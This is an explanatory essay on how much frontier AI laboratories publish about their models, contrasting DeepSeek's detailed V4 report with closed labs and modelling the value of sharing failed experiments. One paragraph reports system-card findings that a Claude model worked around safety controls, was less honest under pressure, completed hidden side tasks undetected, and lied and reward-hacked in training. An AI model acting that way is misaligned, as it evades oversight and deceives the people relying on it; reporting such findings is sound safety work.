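# Open publication and secrecy in frontier AI research, and their effect on the pace of progress

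## What frontier laboratories can publish and how practice has changed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such models, and they differ in how much they tell outsiders. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, describes the design and training of its models in long technical reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models are stronger, publish mostly test results and safety findings. People disagree about whether a laboratory that keeps its methods secret slows down the whole field or only its rivals.

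Commercial logic suggests that a laboratory's secrecy harms its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observed that a company can win a larger share of a market if it patents its innovations or keeps them secret, and that companies entering later can free-ride on the leader's research. They also doubted that AI development has a finish line and suggested that it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. But a leading laboratory also uses ideas that others publish, and it loses access to new ones if the others copy its secrecy. Whether rivals bear most of the harm depends on how large that loss is.

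The effect of publication or secrecy also depends on what "pace of progress" means. It can mean how fast the best model improves, how fast other laboratories catch up with it, or how fast public knowledge grows, meaning what a competent outsider could learn about building such models by reading. If a laboratory finds a better training method and tells no one, the best model improves, other laboratories fall further behind, and public knowledge stays the same. If it instead offers the finished model for download but keeps the method secret, other laboratories can immediately run the same model but learn little about how to build one.

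People usually measure the gap in months. DeepSeek-AI estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its newest model trailed the frontier by about three to six months on reasoning tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Both figures compare released models, so they exclude any unreleased models that the leading laboratories use internally.

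### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first choose an architecture, which specifies the parts of the network, their sizes and how they connect. Most leading models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that use a mechanism called attention to process each word in light of other relevant words. The connections have adjustable numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers. It uses only 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because each layer has 384 small sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only six of them, plus one that all tokens share.

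The next stage is pre-training. Staff collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and feed it to the network, which predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, known as the loss. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

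In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer can check. Reasoning models learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers then build the model into a product with filters, web access and a chat window.

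A training regime consists of the data, optimizer, settings, stages and hardware used to turn an architecture into finished weights. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. A laboratory that fully describes its architecture may therefore still be withholding the details that matter most.

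### What a laboratory can disclose

Each stage leaves something behind that a laboratory can publish or keep.

| Item | Where it arises | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture | Build a network of the same shape |
| Data | Pre-training and post-training | Repeat the training; look for copyrighted text or leaked test questions |
| Settings | Both training stages | Skip an expensive search for learning rates, batch sizes and schedules that work |
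| Code | All stages | Run the same procedure without guessing at what the prose leaves out |
| Weights | End of pre-training (base model) or of post-training | Run and modify the model, without seeing how its developers made it |
| Failed attempts | All stages | Avoid dead ends |
| Test results | Mostly after training | Compare models; learn that a given level of performance is possible |

A laboratory can release a model's weights without publishing its research, and vice versa. Bengio and colleagues rank the options for release by openness. The least open models are unavailable to outsiders. Next come models that outsiders can use only through an app or a programming interface, then open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and finally fully open models, which also come with data and code. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers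 of these models release neither the training code nor the datasets. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), commercial developers seldom publish every element of a model, because they want to keep some competitive edge.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4, but DeepSeek disclosed much more about the model's training settings than about its training data. It published the larger version's peak learning rate (2.0 × 10⁻⁴), largest batch (94.4 million tokens), length of pre-training (33 trillion tokens) and many other details, including the optimizer's constants. It described the training corpus as containing mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", but did not list the sources or give their proportions. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pre-training, places Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen in the same middle tier, with public weights but largely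 undisclosed data mixtures.

The missing data limits what readers can learn from the information DeepSeek does publish. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two new models, beats DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 on most tests with less than half as many weights. DeepSeek attributes this to architecture, data quality and training improvements together. Readers can see the architecture and the settings but not the data, so they cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

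### From open papers to closed reports

Google researchers published most of what the table lists when they introduced the transformer in 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives the number and size of the layers, the standard translation datasets used, the formula for the learning rate, the hardware (one machine with eight graphics chips, which took three and a half days to train the larger model) and a link to the code. It also includes a table of variants, some of which performed worse. Reducing the attention mechanism to a single "head" lowered the score on the usual measure of translation quality by 0.9 points, and using too many heads also lowered it.

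Others made more use of the paper than Google did. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, wrote that its wide circulation greatly accelerated the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. Google had patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarks in a Chinese science-news report, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, and the episode has become a standard cautionary tale in the industry.

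When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Its first well-known exception to this policy was GPT-2, a language model that it released in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the version with 124 million weights in February 2019, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version nine months after the first. It gave misuse as its reason for the delay, naming fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

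OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of the larger GPT-2 models but had already described the method, which limited what the delay could achieve. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking with researchers, but the Brown group published, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

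In the same period OpenAI published one of its most useful planning tools. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as its developers add weights, data or training compute. When the number of weights N is the only limit, the loss is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so doubling the weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A laboratory can use curves like this to forecast the loss of a large training run before starting it. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

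Much of the field followed OpenAI's recipe, which was wrong. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute budget (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. DeepMind could identify this problem because OpenAI had described its procedure.

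By then OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and two other very large models had each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many weights as Gopher and trained on more than four times as much text. It used the same compute and beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Open publication had spread the expensive mistake of training very large models on too little text, but it also spread the correction, and OpenAI, which had published first, learned a better method from a competitor. This is only one case, but it shows that a leading laboratory can miss out on its competitors' improvements when everyone stops publishing.

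OpenAI broke with the practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the model's size and any further details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It said it planned to share more with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

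The GPT-4 report included exam scores and a system card (an account of the model's abilities, risks and safety tests). It also showed that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But the graph of that result gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could check the prediction without learning how much compute the model had taken.

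OpenAI's two reasons, competition and safety, are hard to separate. It withheld GPT-2's weights over concerns about misuse but described the method. With GPT-4 it withheld the method too, naming competition first, and did not say which omission served which purpose. Knowing the number of weights in a model is of little help to a spammer, but a rival could use it to judge which designs work well. A better safety argument is that details would help less careful developers build equally strong systems. But commercial interest is a reason to withhold the same details, so an outsider cannot tell which reason explains the decision. OpenAI has not returned to its earlier practice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) contrasts the full research paper for GPT-3 with the scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series.

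Other companies also became more secretive. In February 2024 Albergotti reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how Gemini works. Anthropic said that it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the one exception, and continued to publish research and release its Llama models. This evidence comes from a journalist's interviews, not a count of papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford, whom Albergotti interviewed, thought that big companies still published plenty, but less often about how their most advanced models work.

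DeepSeek, by contrast, published a detailed account of its methods at the end of that year. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the architecture, a scheme for training with low-precision arithmetic, the methods that kept 2,048 chips busy while they exchanged data, and advice to chip makers. It also gives the cost of the final training run as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and the cost of that work remains unpublished.

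### The position in December 2026

Laboratories now differ in how much they publish. DeepSeek still releases downloadable weights with detailed reports, the leading American laboratories say little about how they build their strongest models, and Google DeepMind delays some of its papers. Many younger companies publish few papers. 许 describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues of 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion, more than half of which had never taken a leading part in a paper or preprint. The study did not track blog posts, where much of this research now appears. In October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). But on November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,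 published some of the company's internal pre-training measurements for the first time. They track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. A Chinese business-news report, 第一财经's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. (Standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these are presumably logarithms or some other rescaling.) The same report cites more than 20 insiders who say that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models that are advancing quickly in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research itself. If they are right, outsiders can no longer directly observe how fast the best model is improving.

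## What DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose about architecture and training

The document released with a model is outsiders' main source of information about how the laboratory built it. DeepSeek publishes a technical report, OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, and Google usually publishes a model card, which is similar but shorter.

The table below grades recent documents from each laboratory: DeepSeek's V4 report and its model card (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025). "Stated" means an engineer could use the information as it stands. "Partly stated" means the laboratory names a category or method but leaves out important amounts. The grades cover the passages about the model and its training, not the test results.

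| Item | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Stated: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active per token (Pro) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attention design | Stated, with code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Optimizer | Stated, with constants | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training tokens | Stated: 33 trillion (Pro) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
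| Data sources | Partly stated: categories | Partly stated: categories, crawler, cutoff date | Partly stated: categories | Partly stated: categories |
| Hardware and compute | Partly stated: readers can estimate the compute | Not stated | Partly stated: Google's own chips, no number | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Later training | Partly stated: detailed method, little on data | Partly stated: general aim | Partly stated: kinds of data | Partly stated: reinforcement learning for reasoning |

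The Google and OpenAI columns describe models that those companies have since replaced. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "Model Data and Training" section starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the chapter on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning takes up 28 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has a section on data and training.

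The Anthropic column is more current. In November, Anthropic replaced the 5.1 models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences in its summary of training.

DeepSeek's disclosures differ from those of the other three laboratories mostly on architecture and settings. All four describe their training data only in broad categories, though Anthropic is in some ways more specific than DeepSeek. Anthropic says that it used openly accessible web material, datasets from both public and private sources, and synthetic data that other models had produced. It names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and says that the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of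 a website they may visit. It also gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. DeepSeek's model card gives neither a crawler name nor a cutoff date. Website owners can therefore search their server logs for Anthropic's crawler but would not know what to look for to find DeepSeek's.

### How V4 compresses attention

DeepSeek's account of attention in V4 is a good example of a detailed disclosure. In ordinary attention, each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. It keeps the old keys and values in a memory store called the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. After a million tokens, each layer holds a million entries and compares every new token with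 all of them, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

V4 reduces this work by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries. It does so at two different rates, in two kinds of layer.

Layers of the first kind use what DeepSeek calls compressed sparse attention, which creates one entry for every four tokens. The layer computes 512 numbers to store for each token, along with 512 scores for how much each of those numbers should count. A softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, then sets each token's share. The entry is the sum

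C = Σ S_j ⊙ C_j,

where C_j is the list for token j, S_j holds its shares, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The sum runs over eight tokens, the current four and the previous four, so neighbouring entries overlap. This presumably softens the boundaries between blocks. Since the layer still adds only one entry per four tokens, a million tokens produce 250,000 entries.

Comparing each new token with 250,000 entries would still be slow, so the layer first selects the most relevant ones. A small component called the lightning indexer keeps a shorter key of 128 numbers for each entry. It gives entry s a score for the new token t:

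I(t,s) = Σ_h w(t,h) · ReLU(q(t,h) · K(s)).

Here K(s) is the short key, q(t,h) is one of 64 short queries that the indexer computes from the new token, w(t,h) is the importance of that query, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores (512 in the smaller Flash model) and applies full attention only to them. The indexer still scores all 250,000 entries, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, but each comparison takes little compute. The indexer multiplies four-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek also stored the resulting scores in 16 bits instead of 32, which doubled the speed of the selection step while preserving 99.7% of the selected entries.

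Layers of the second kind use heavily compressed attention. They merge every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. That is few enough for each new token to attend to all of them, so these layers have no selection step. V4-Pro uses heavily compressed attention in its first two layers and alternates between the two kinds in the other 59.

A compressed entry is available only once its block is complete, so a token cannot attend to the tokens just before it in its own block through compressed entries. Because those tokens often matter most, both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The numbers for a million-token input to V4-Pro are as follows.

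| Kind of layer | Tokens per entry | Compressed entries in memory | Entries in full attention for each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, for comparison | 1 | None (1,000,000 uncompressed) | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse attention | 4 | 250,000 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens |
| Heavily compressed attention | 128 | About 7,800 | About 7,800, plus 128 recent tokens |

The first kind of layer can find a specific passage but skips more than 99% of the entries, while the second covers the whole text only coarsely. Alternating between them lets the network do both.

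DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for the KV cache. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. V3.2 was already fairly efficient because it selected entries with an indexer, though it did not merge tokens first. The savings depend on long inputs. On a short prompt, attention accounts for little of the work, and V4-Pro should need roughly a third more operations than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion weights per token instead of 37 billion.

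*DeepSeek-V4* contains enough detail for a reader to check one of its memory claims by hand. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2% of what a common attention design would need at a million tokens. Each entry in V4 takes 576 bytes, because it has 64 numbers for position at two bytes each and 448 others at one byte each. About 30 layers hold 250,000 entries each, or 4.3 gigabytes in all. The indexer's keys add about 0.5 gigabytes and the heavily compressed layers about 0.1, which brings the cache to 4.9 gigabytes. The common design stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 two-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes per layer. With 61 layers and a million tokens, that comes to 250 gigabytes. V4's 4.9 gigabytes is about 2% of that, as DeepSeek reported.

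No one can do this calculation for Claude or GPT-5, because their developers have not published the number of layers or the size of an entry. DeepSeek's published settings are enough to calculate how much memory the design saves, but not how much accuracy is lost to compression. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V4-Pro's base model scored 51.5 and V3.2's scored 40.2, but V4 is also larger and was trained on different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of compression. DeepSeek's description of the architecture does not compare its compression rates, 4 and 128, with others, so a rival could copy them without knowing whether 8 and 64 would have worked as well.

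### The rest of DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek is just as specific about the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors. It trained most of V4 with Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, because training converges faster and is more stable with Muon than with AdamW, the usual choice. It kept AdamW for a few parts, including the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

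An adjustment to a matrix of weights combines many independent directions, each with its own strength, and normally a few strong directions dominate. Muon makes all the strengths about equal. Doing this exactly would be slow, so it repeatedly applies a cheap formula that changes each strength s to

a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵.

DeepSeek applies the formula ten times. In the first eight rounds it uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. These values raise small strengths quickly but do not make them settle at 1, because a strength of 1 becomes 0.70. In the last two rounds it uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which leave a strength of 1 unchanged and move nearby strengths towards it. Another laboratory could use these six numbers without repeating the experiments that produced them.

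V4 also changes how layers pass information along. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal. V4 carries four such signals in parallel and mixes them between layers:

X_next = B·X + C·F(A·X),

where X holds the four signals, F is the layer itself, A and C connect the layer to the signals, and B is a small matrix that mixes them. An earlier version of this idea often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek solved the problem by requiring the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one, so that the mixing cannot amplify the signals, however many layers they pass through. The program produces such a matrix by rescaling the columns and then the rows, 20 times over. After some engineering, the scheme added 6.7% to the running time of the affected training step. (DeepSeek published two further fixes for instability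 that it cannot yet explain.)

DeepSeek describes the training schedule less completely. Both models started on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and moved on to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4-Flash trained with dense attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000. V4-Pro had a "longer" dense stage, but DeepSeek does not say how long. It also does not say how many tokens each model processed at each sequence length, or how quickly the batches grew from their "small" starting size. A laboratory that wanted to repeat the training would have to guess these values or find them by experiment.

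DeepSeek describes its post-training in detail. It first trained a separate specialist model for each field, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had already published. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For tasks that a computer cannot check, DeepSeek had the model in training grade answers against written rubrics, rather than training a separate scoring model, and used reinforcement learning to improve its grading too.

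More than ten specialists then served as teachers for a single final model, a form of distillation in which DeepSeek's own models supply the outputs. The student model writes an answer. At each step, a teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. Training then reduces the total

L = Σ w_i · D(student ‖ teacher_i),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and w_i is the importance of teacher i. Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections in the situations that its own answers lead to. Earlier projects usually saved computation by estimating D from the one token that the student chose. DeepSeek found that this made the training signal noisy and often unstable, so it compared the probabilities of the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

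Some of the most useful disclosures concern training infrastructure. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, even when a model is halfway through writing an answer for reinforcement learning. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would fill the training data with short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and teach the model to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model produces it and resuming from there. A rival that did not know about this problem could train a worse model for months without finding the cause.

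DeepSeek's released code covers less than its report does. The company refers readers to its published implementation for details of attention that the report omits, but this code is for running the model, not for training it. DeepSeek has also released the program that overlaps computation with communication between chips. In ordinary use, the model ran 1.50 to 1.73 times faster with this program than with strong alternatives. The company has described its training framework but not released it.

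### What DeepSeek withholds

The largest omission in DeepSeek's report is the data. The report gives only broad categories and a few differences between the V4 corpus and V3's. The newer corpus is larger and more multilingual, and it has more scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk, since models that train on too much machine-written text can deteriorate, but the report does not include the filtering code. DeepSeek also added records of agent tasks partway through training to improve coding.

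On pre-training data, the model card adds only a legal classification: public data from the internet and licensed data from third parties. It names neither the websites nor the licensors. DeepSeek's researchers produce question-and-answer pairs for later training, and a small portion of these may come from users' input, which the company says it anonymises. The card gives no figure for that portion. A publisher that suspected DeepSeek of using its books could not confirm it from either document, although it could test the downloadable weights for memorised passages.

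DeepSeek also does not publish its post-training data. It omits the number of examples or questions, the grading rubrics and the weight w_i of each teacher, which it says typically depends on how important the field is. V4 has three modes that use different amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek created them with different penalties for long answers but did not publish the penalties. It refers to its earlier papers for most reinforcement-learning settings.

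DeepSeek's account of V4's architecture and training omits the figures for chips, hours and cost that the company gave for V3. DeepSeek tested its communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but those tests don't show which chips trained the model.

Readers can still estimate the training compute. A common rule is that training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. For V4-Pro this gives

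6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, which had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro's pre-training therefore took roughly three times as much arithmetic. If DeepSeek's chips worked at the same rate as they did for V3, the run would have needed about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. But different chips or lower-precision arithmetic could change that figure greatly, and the estimate omits attention, post-training and earlier experiments.

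### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish instead

OpenAI's most detailed recent disclosures about architecture concern models that are not its best. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows commercial use. The gpt-oss model card includes many of the kinds of details that OpenAI had refused to reveal about GPT-4. The larger model has 117 billion weights in 36 layers and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, four of which process each token. Half of the layers attend to the whole text and the other half only to the latest 128 tokens. When OpenAI later adapted these models to classify harmful content, it referred readers to the same card for their architecture and development.

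OpenAI disclosed that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek did not give a comparable figure for V4. OpenAI was as vague as the other developers about its data, mentioning "trillions of tokens" of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. It said that post-training used techniques similar to those for o3, then its leading reasoning model, but did not give the details. The model card shows how OpenAI designs an efficient small model, which may or may not resemble its large ones.

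The information OpenAI published was still useful to competitors. In ordinary attention, the weights given to tokens must add up to one, so each attention head has to draw on something even when no earlier token is relevant. The gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator that lets the total fall close to zero. DeepSeek's V4 does the same, and DeepSeek credits the feature to a 2025 OpenAI publication and earlier academic work.

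For its strongest models, OpenAI describes results more than methods. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Competitors learn little from this, because every large laboratory invests in those areas.

Google also discloses more about its open-weight models than about its stronger, closed ones. It distributes the Gemma 4 family, which includes *Gemma 4 31B*, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a technical report. The stronger Gemini models come with model cards. Google said that the Gemini 3 Pro card contained more essential information than earlier ones, and hoped that details about the training dataset would help developers. According to the card, the model is a mixture-of-experts transformer, the same broad family as V4, and Google trained it on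 its own chips, called TPUs. The card does not give the number of experts, layers or weights.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) was a full technical report and gave more detail about hardware. Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over more than one data centre. The report omitted the size of the models and the number of training tokens. Rivals can use the scale of the cluster to judge how much Google is willing to spend, but they can't learn from it how to match the result for less.

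Google's research papers have had more influence on how others build models. DeepSeek's V4 lets all its attention heads share one set of key-value entries, a method called multi-query attention that Noam Shazeer published at Google in 2019. Its experts use SwiGLU, a function Shazeer published in 2020. Google researchers kept proposing new architectures after the company stopped describing Gemini in detail. Titans, published at the end of 2024, adds a memory module that keeps learning while the model reads. The researchers tested it on models with at most 760 million weights. Readers can use the paper to try the idea at a larger scale, but they cannot tell from it whether Gemini uses anything similar.

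Anthropic has not released an open-weight Claude model, and it publishes less about architecture than DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Claude Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The system card for version 5.1 has more than 200 pages, including less than one page on training data and process and 27 on the model's welfare.

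Many of the other pages in Anthropic's card contain information that DeepSeek does not give about V4 in its report or model card. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls to complete a task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It also reported that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection. A seven-page review of training data covers lying and reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) during reinforcement learning. A competitor can learn from this what might go wrong in training a similar model, but not how to train one.

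Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is more detailed. In March 2025 its researchers traced individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. They found, for example, that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often selected candidate rhyming words before it began the second line. They published the method, and Anthropic later released code for applying it to open-weight models from Google and Meta. Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment on Haiku because they do not have its weights, so much of the value of publishing the method depends on other companies releasing the weights of their models.

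### Fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation in Seattle, discloses much more about its OLMo models than DeepSeek does about its own. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3's weights, training data and code, along with copies of the model saved at different points in training. The largest version has 32 billion weights, and its pre-training data comes to about six trillion tokens. A researcher can look up whether a test question was in the training text, or take a saved copy, change the data for the next stage and measure the effect. Experiments like the latter could separate the contribution of V4's data from that of its architecture, but DeepSeek's release does not allow them. V4-Pro is much larger, with 50 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3 model, and trained on more than five times as much text. Ai2 has shown that a laboratory can publish everything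 about a capable model of moderate size, but no laboratory has yet done so for a frontier model.

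## Failed approaches and who reports them

Weights, data and code show how a laboratory made the model it released, but not necessarily what it tried first and abandoned. Most of the money goes into that earlier work. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports the same pattern at other laboratories. If an experiment costs millions of dollars and fails, a rival that reads about it can avoid paying to repeat it.

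### What sharing a failure saves

Suppose four laboratories are searching a list of 20 candidate methods, exactly one of which works. Each test takes one training run, all runs cost the same, and each laboratory does one run per round. Assume also that no laboratory starts with a reason to favor any method, and that test results are always correct and apply to every laboratory.

If the laboratories work in secret, each tests the methods in random order until it finds the one that works. Each needs 10.5 runs on average, so the four together need 42. The first success comes much earlier, after about 4.5 rounds on average. This figure is the sum, for k from 1 to 20, of the chance that no laboratory has succeeded before round k, which is ((21 − k)/20)⁴. If the laboratories instead divide the list and share every result, each has five methods to test. The success is equally likely to come in any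 of the five rounds, so they need 3 rounds and 12 runs on average.

Two arrangements in between show how much of the saving comes from sharing failures.

| Arrangement | Rounds to first success | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything secret | 4.5 | 42 |
| Only the success published, after which everyone stops | 4.5 | 18 |
| All results published each round, but no division of the list | 3.35 | 13.4 |
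| All results published and the list divided | 3 | 12 |

In this model, publishing the success saves 24 runs by helping the other laboratories catch up, but it doesn't make the first success come any sooner. Publishing the failures as well saves only about five or six more runs, but it speeds up the frontier itself, bringing the first success forward by more than a round. Real laboratories may lose more time to secrecy, because their researchers read the same papers and have similar hunches. If all four secretly tried the methods in the same order, the first success would take 10.5 rounds.

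A company may still prefer to let its rivals waste training runs on approaches it knows have failed. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms choosing between two lines of research. Each firm gains when the other works in the wrong direction, so neither reveals its dead ends. The firms repeat each other's failures and abandon the risky line too early. The law does little to change this. Patents reward successful research, but *Rewarding Failure* (Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki) points out that a firm has no easy way to profit from disclosing a failure, even though the information would help others.

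### Two methods that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek described two methods that failed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model that it trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The company had tried both early in the project.

The first was a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle this helps because a reward for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. DeepSeek ran into three problems. It is hard to define a "step" in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. The model being trained also learns to exploit the scoring network's mistakes, and retraining that network takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek found process reward models good at picking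 the best of several finished answers, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go-playing program, AlphaGo. AlphaGo explores a tree of possible moves, guided by a value model that estimates how promising each position is. The search results then train the value model, which improves the next search. DeepSeek had its model mark off separate reasoning steps, searched over them for answers, and trained both the model and the value model on the results.

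A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that had worked for AlphaGo. Search could still improve the answers of a finished model.

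DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove that either method could not produce good reasoning models. It gave reasons for each failure but no scores, model sizes or computing costs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an outside study of how research ideas develop, still used the account, including both failures in its reconstruction of R1's history.

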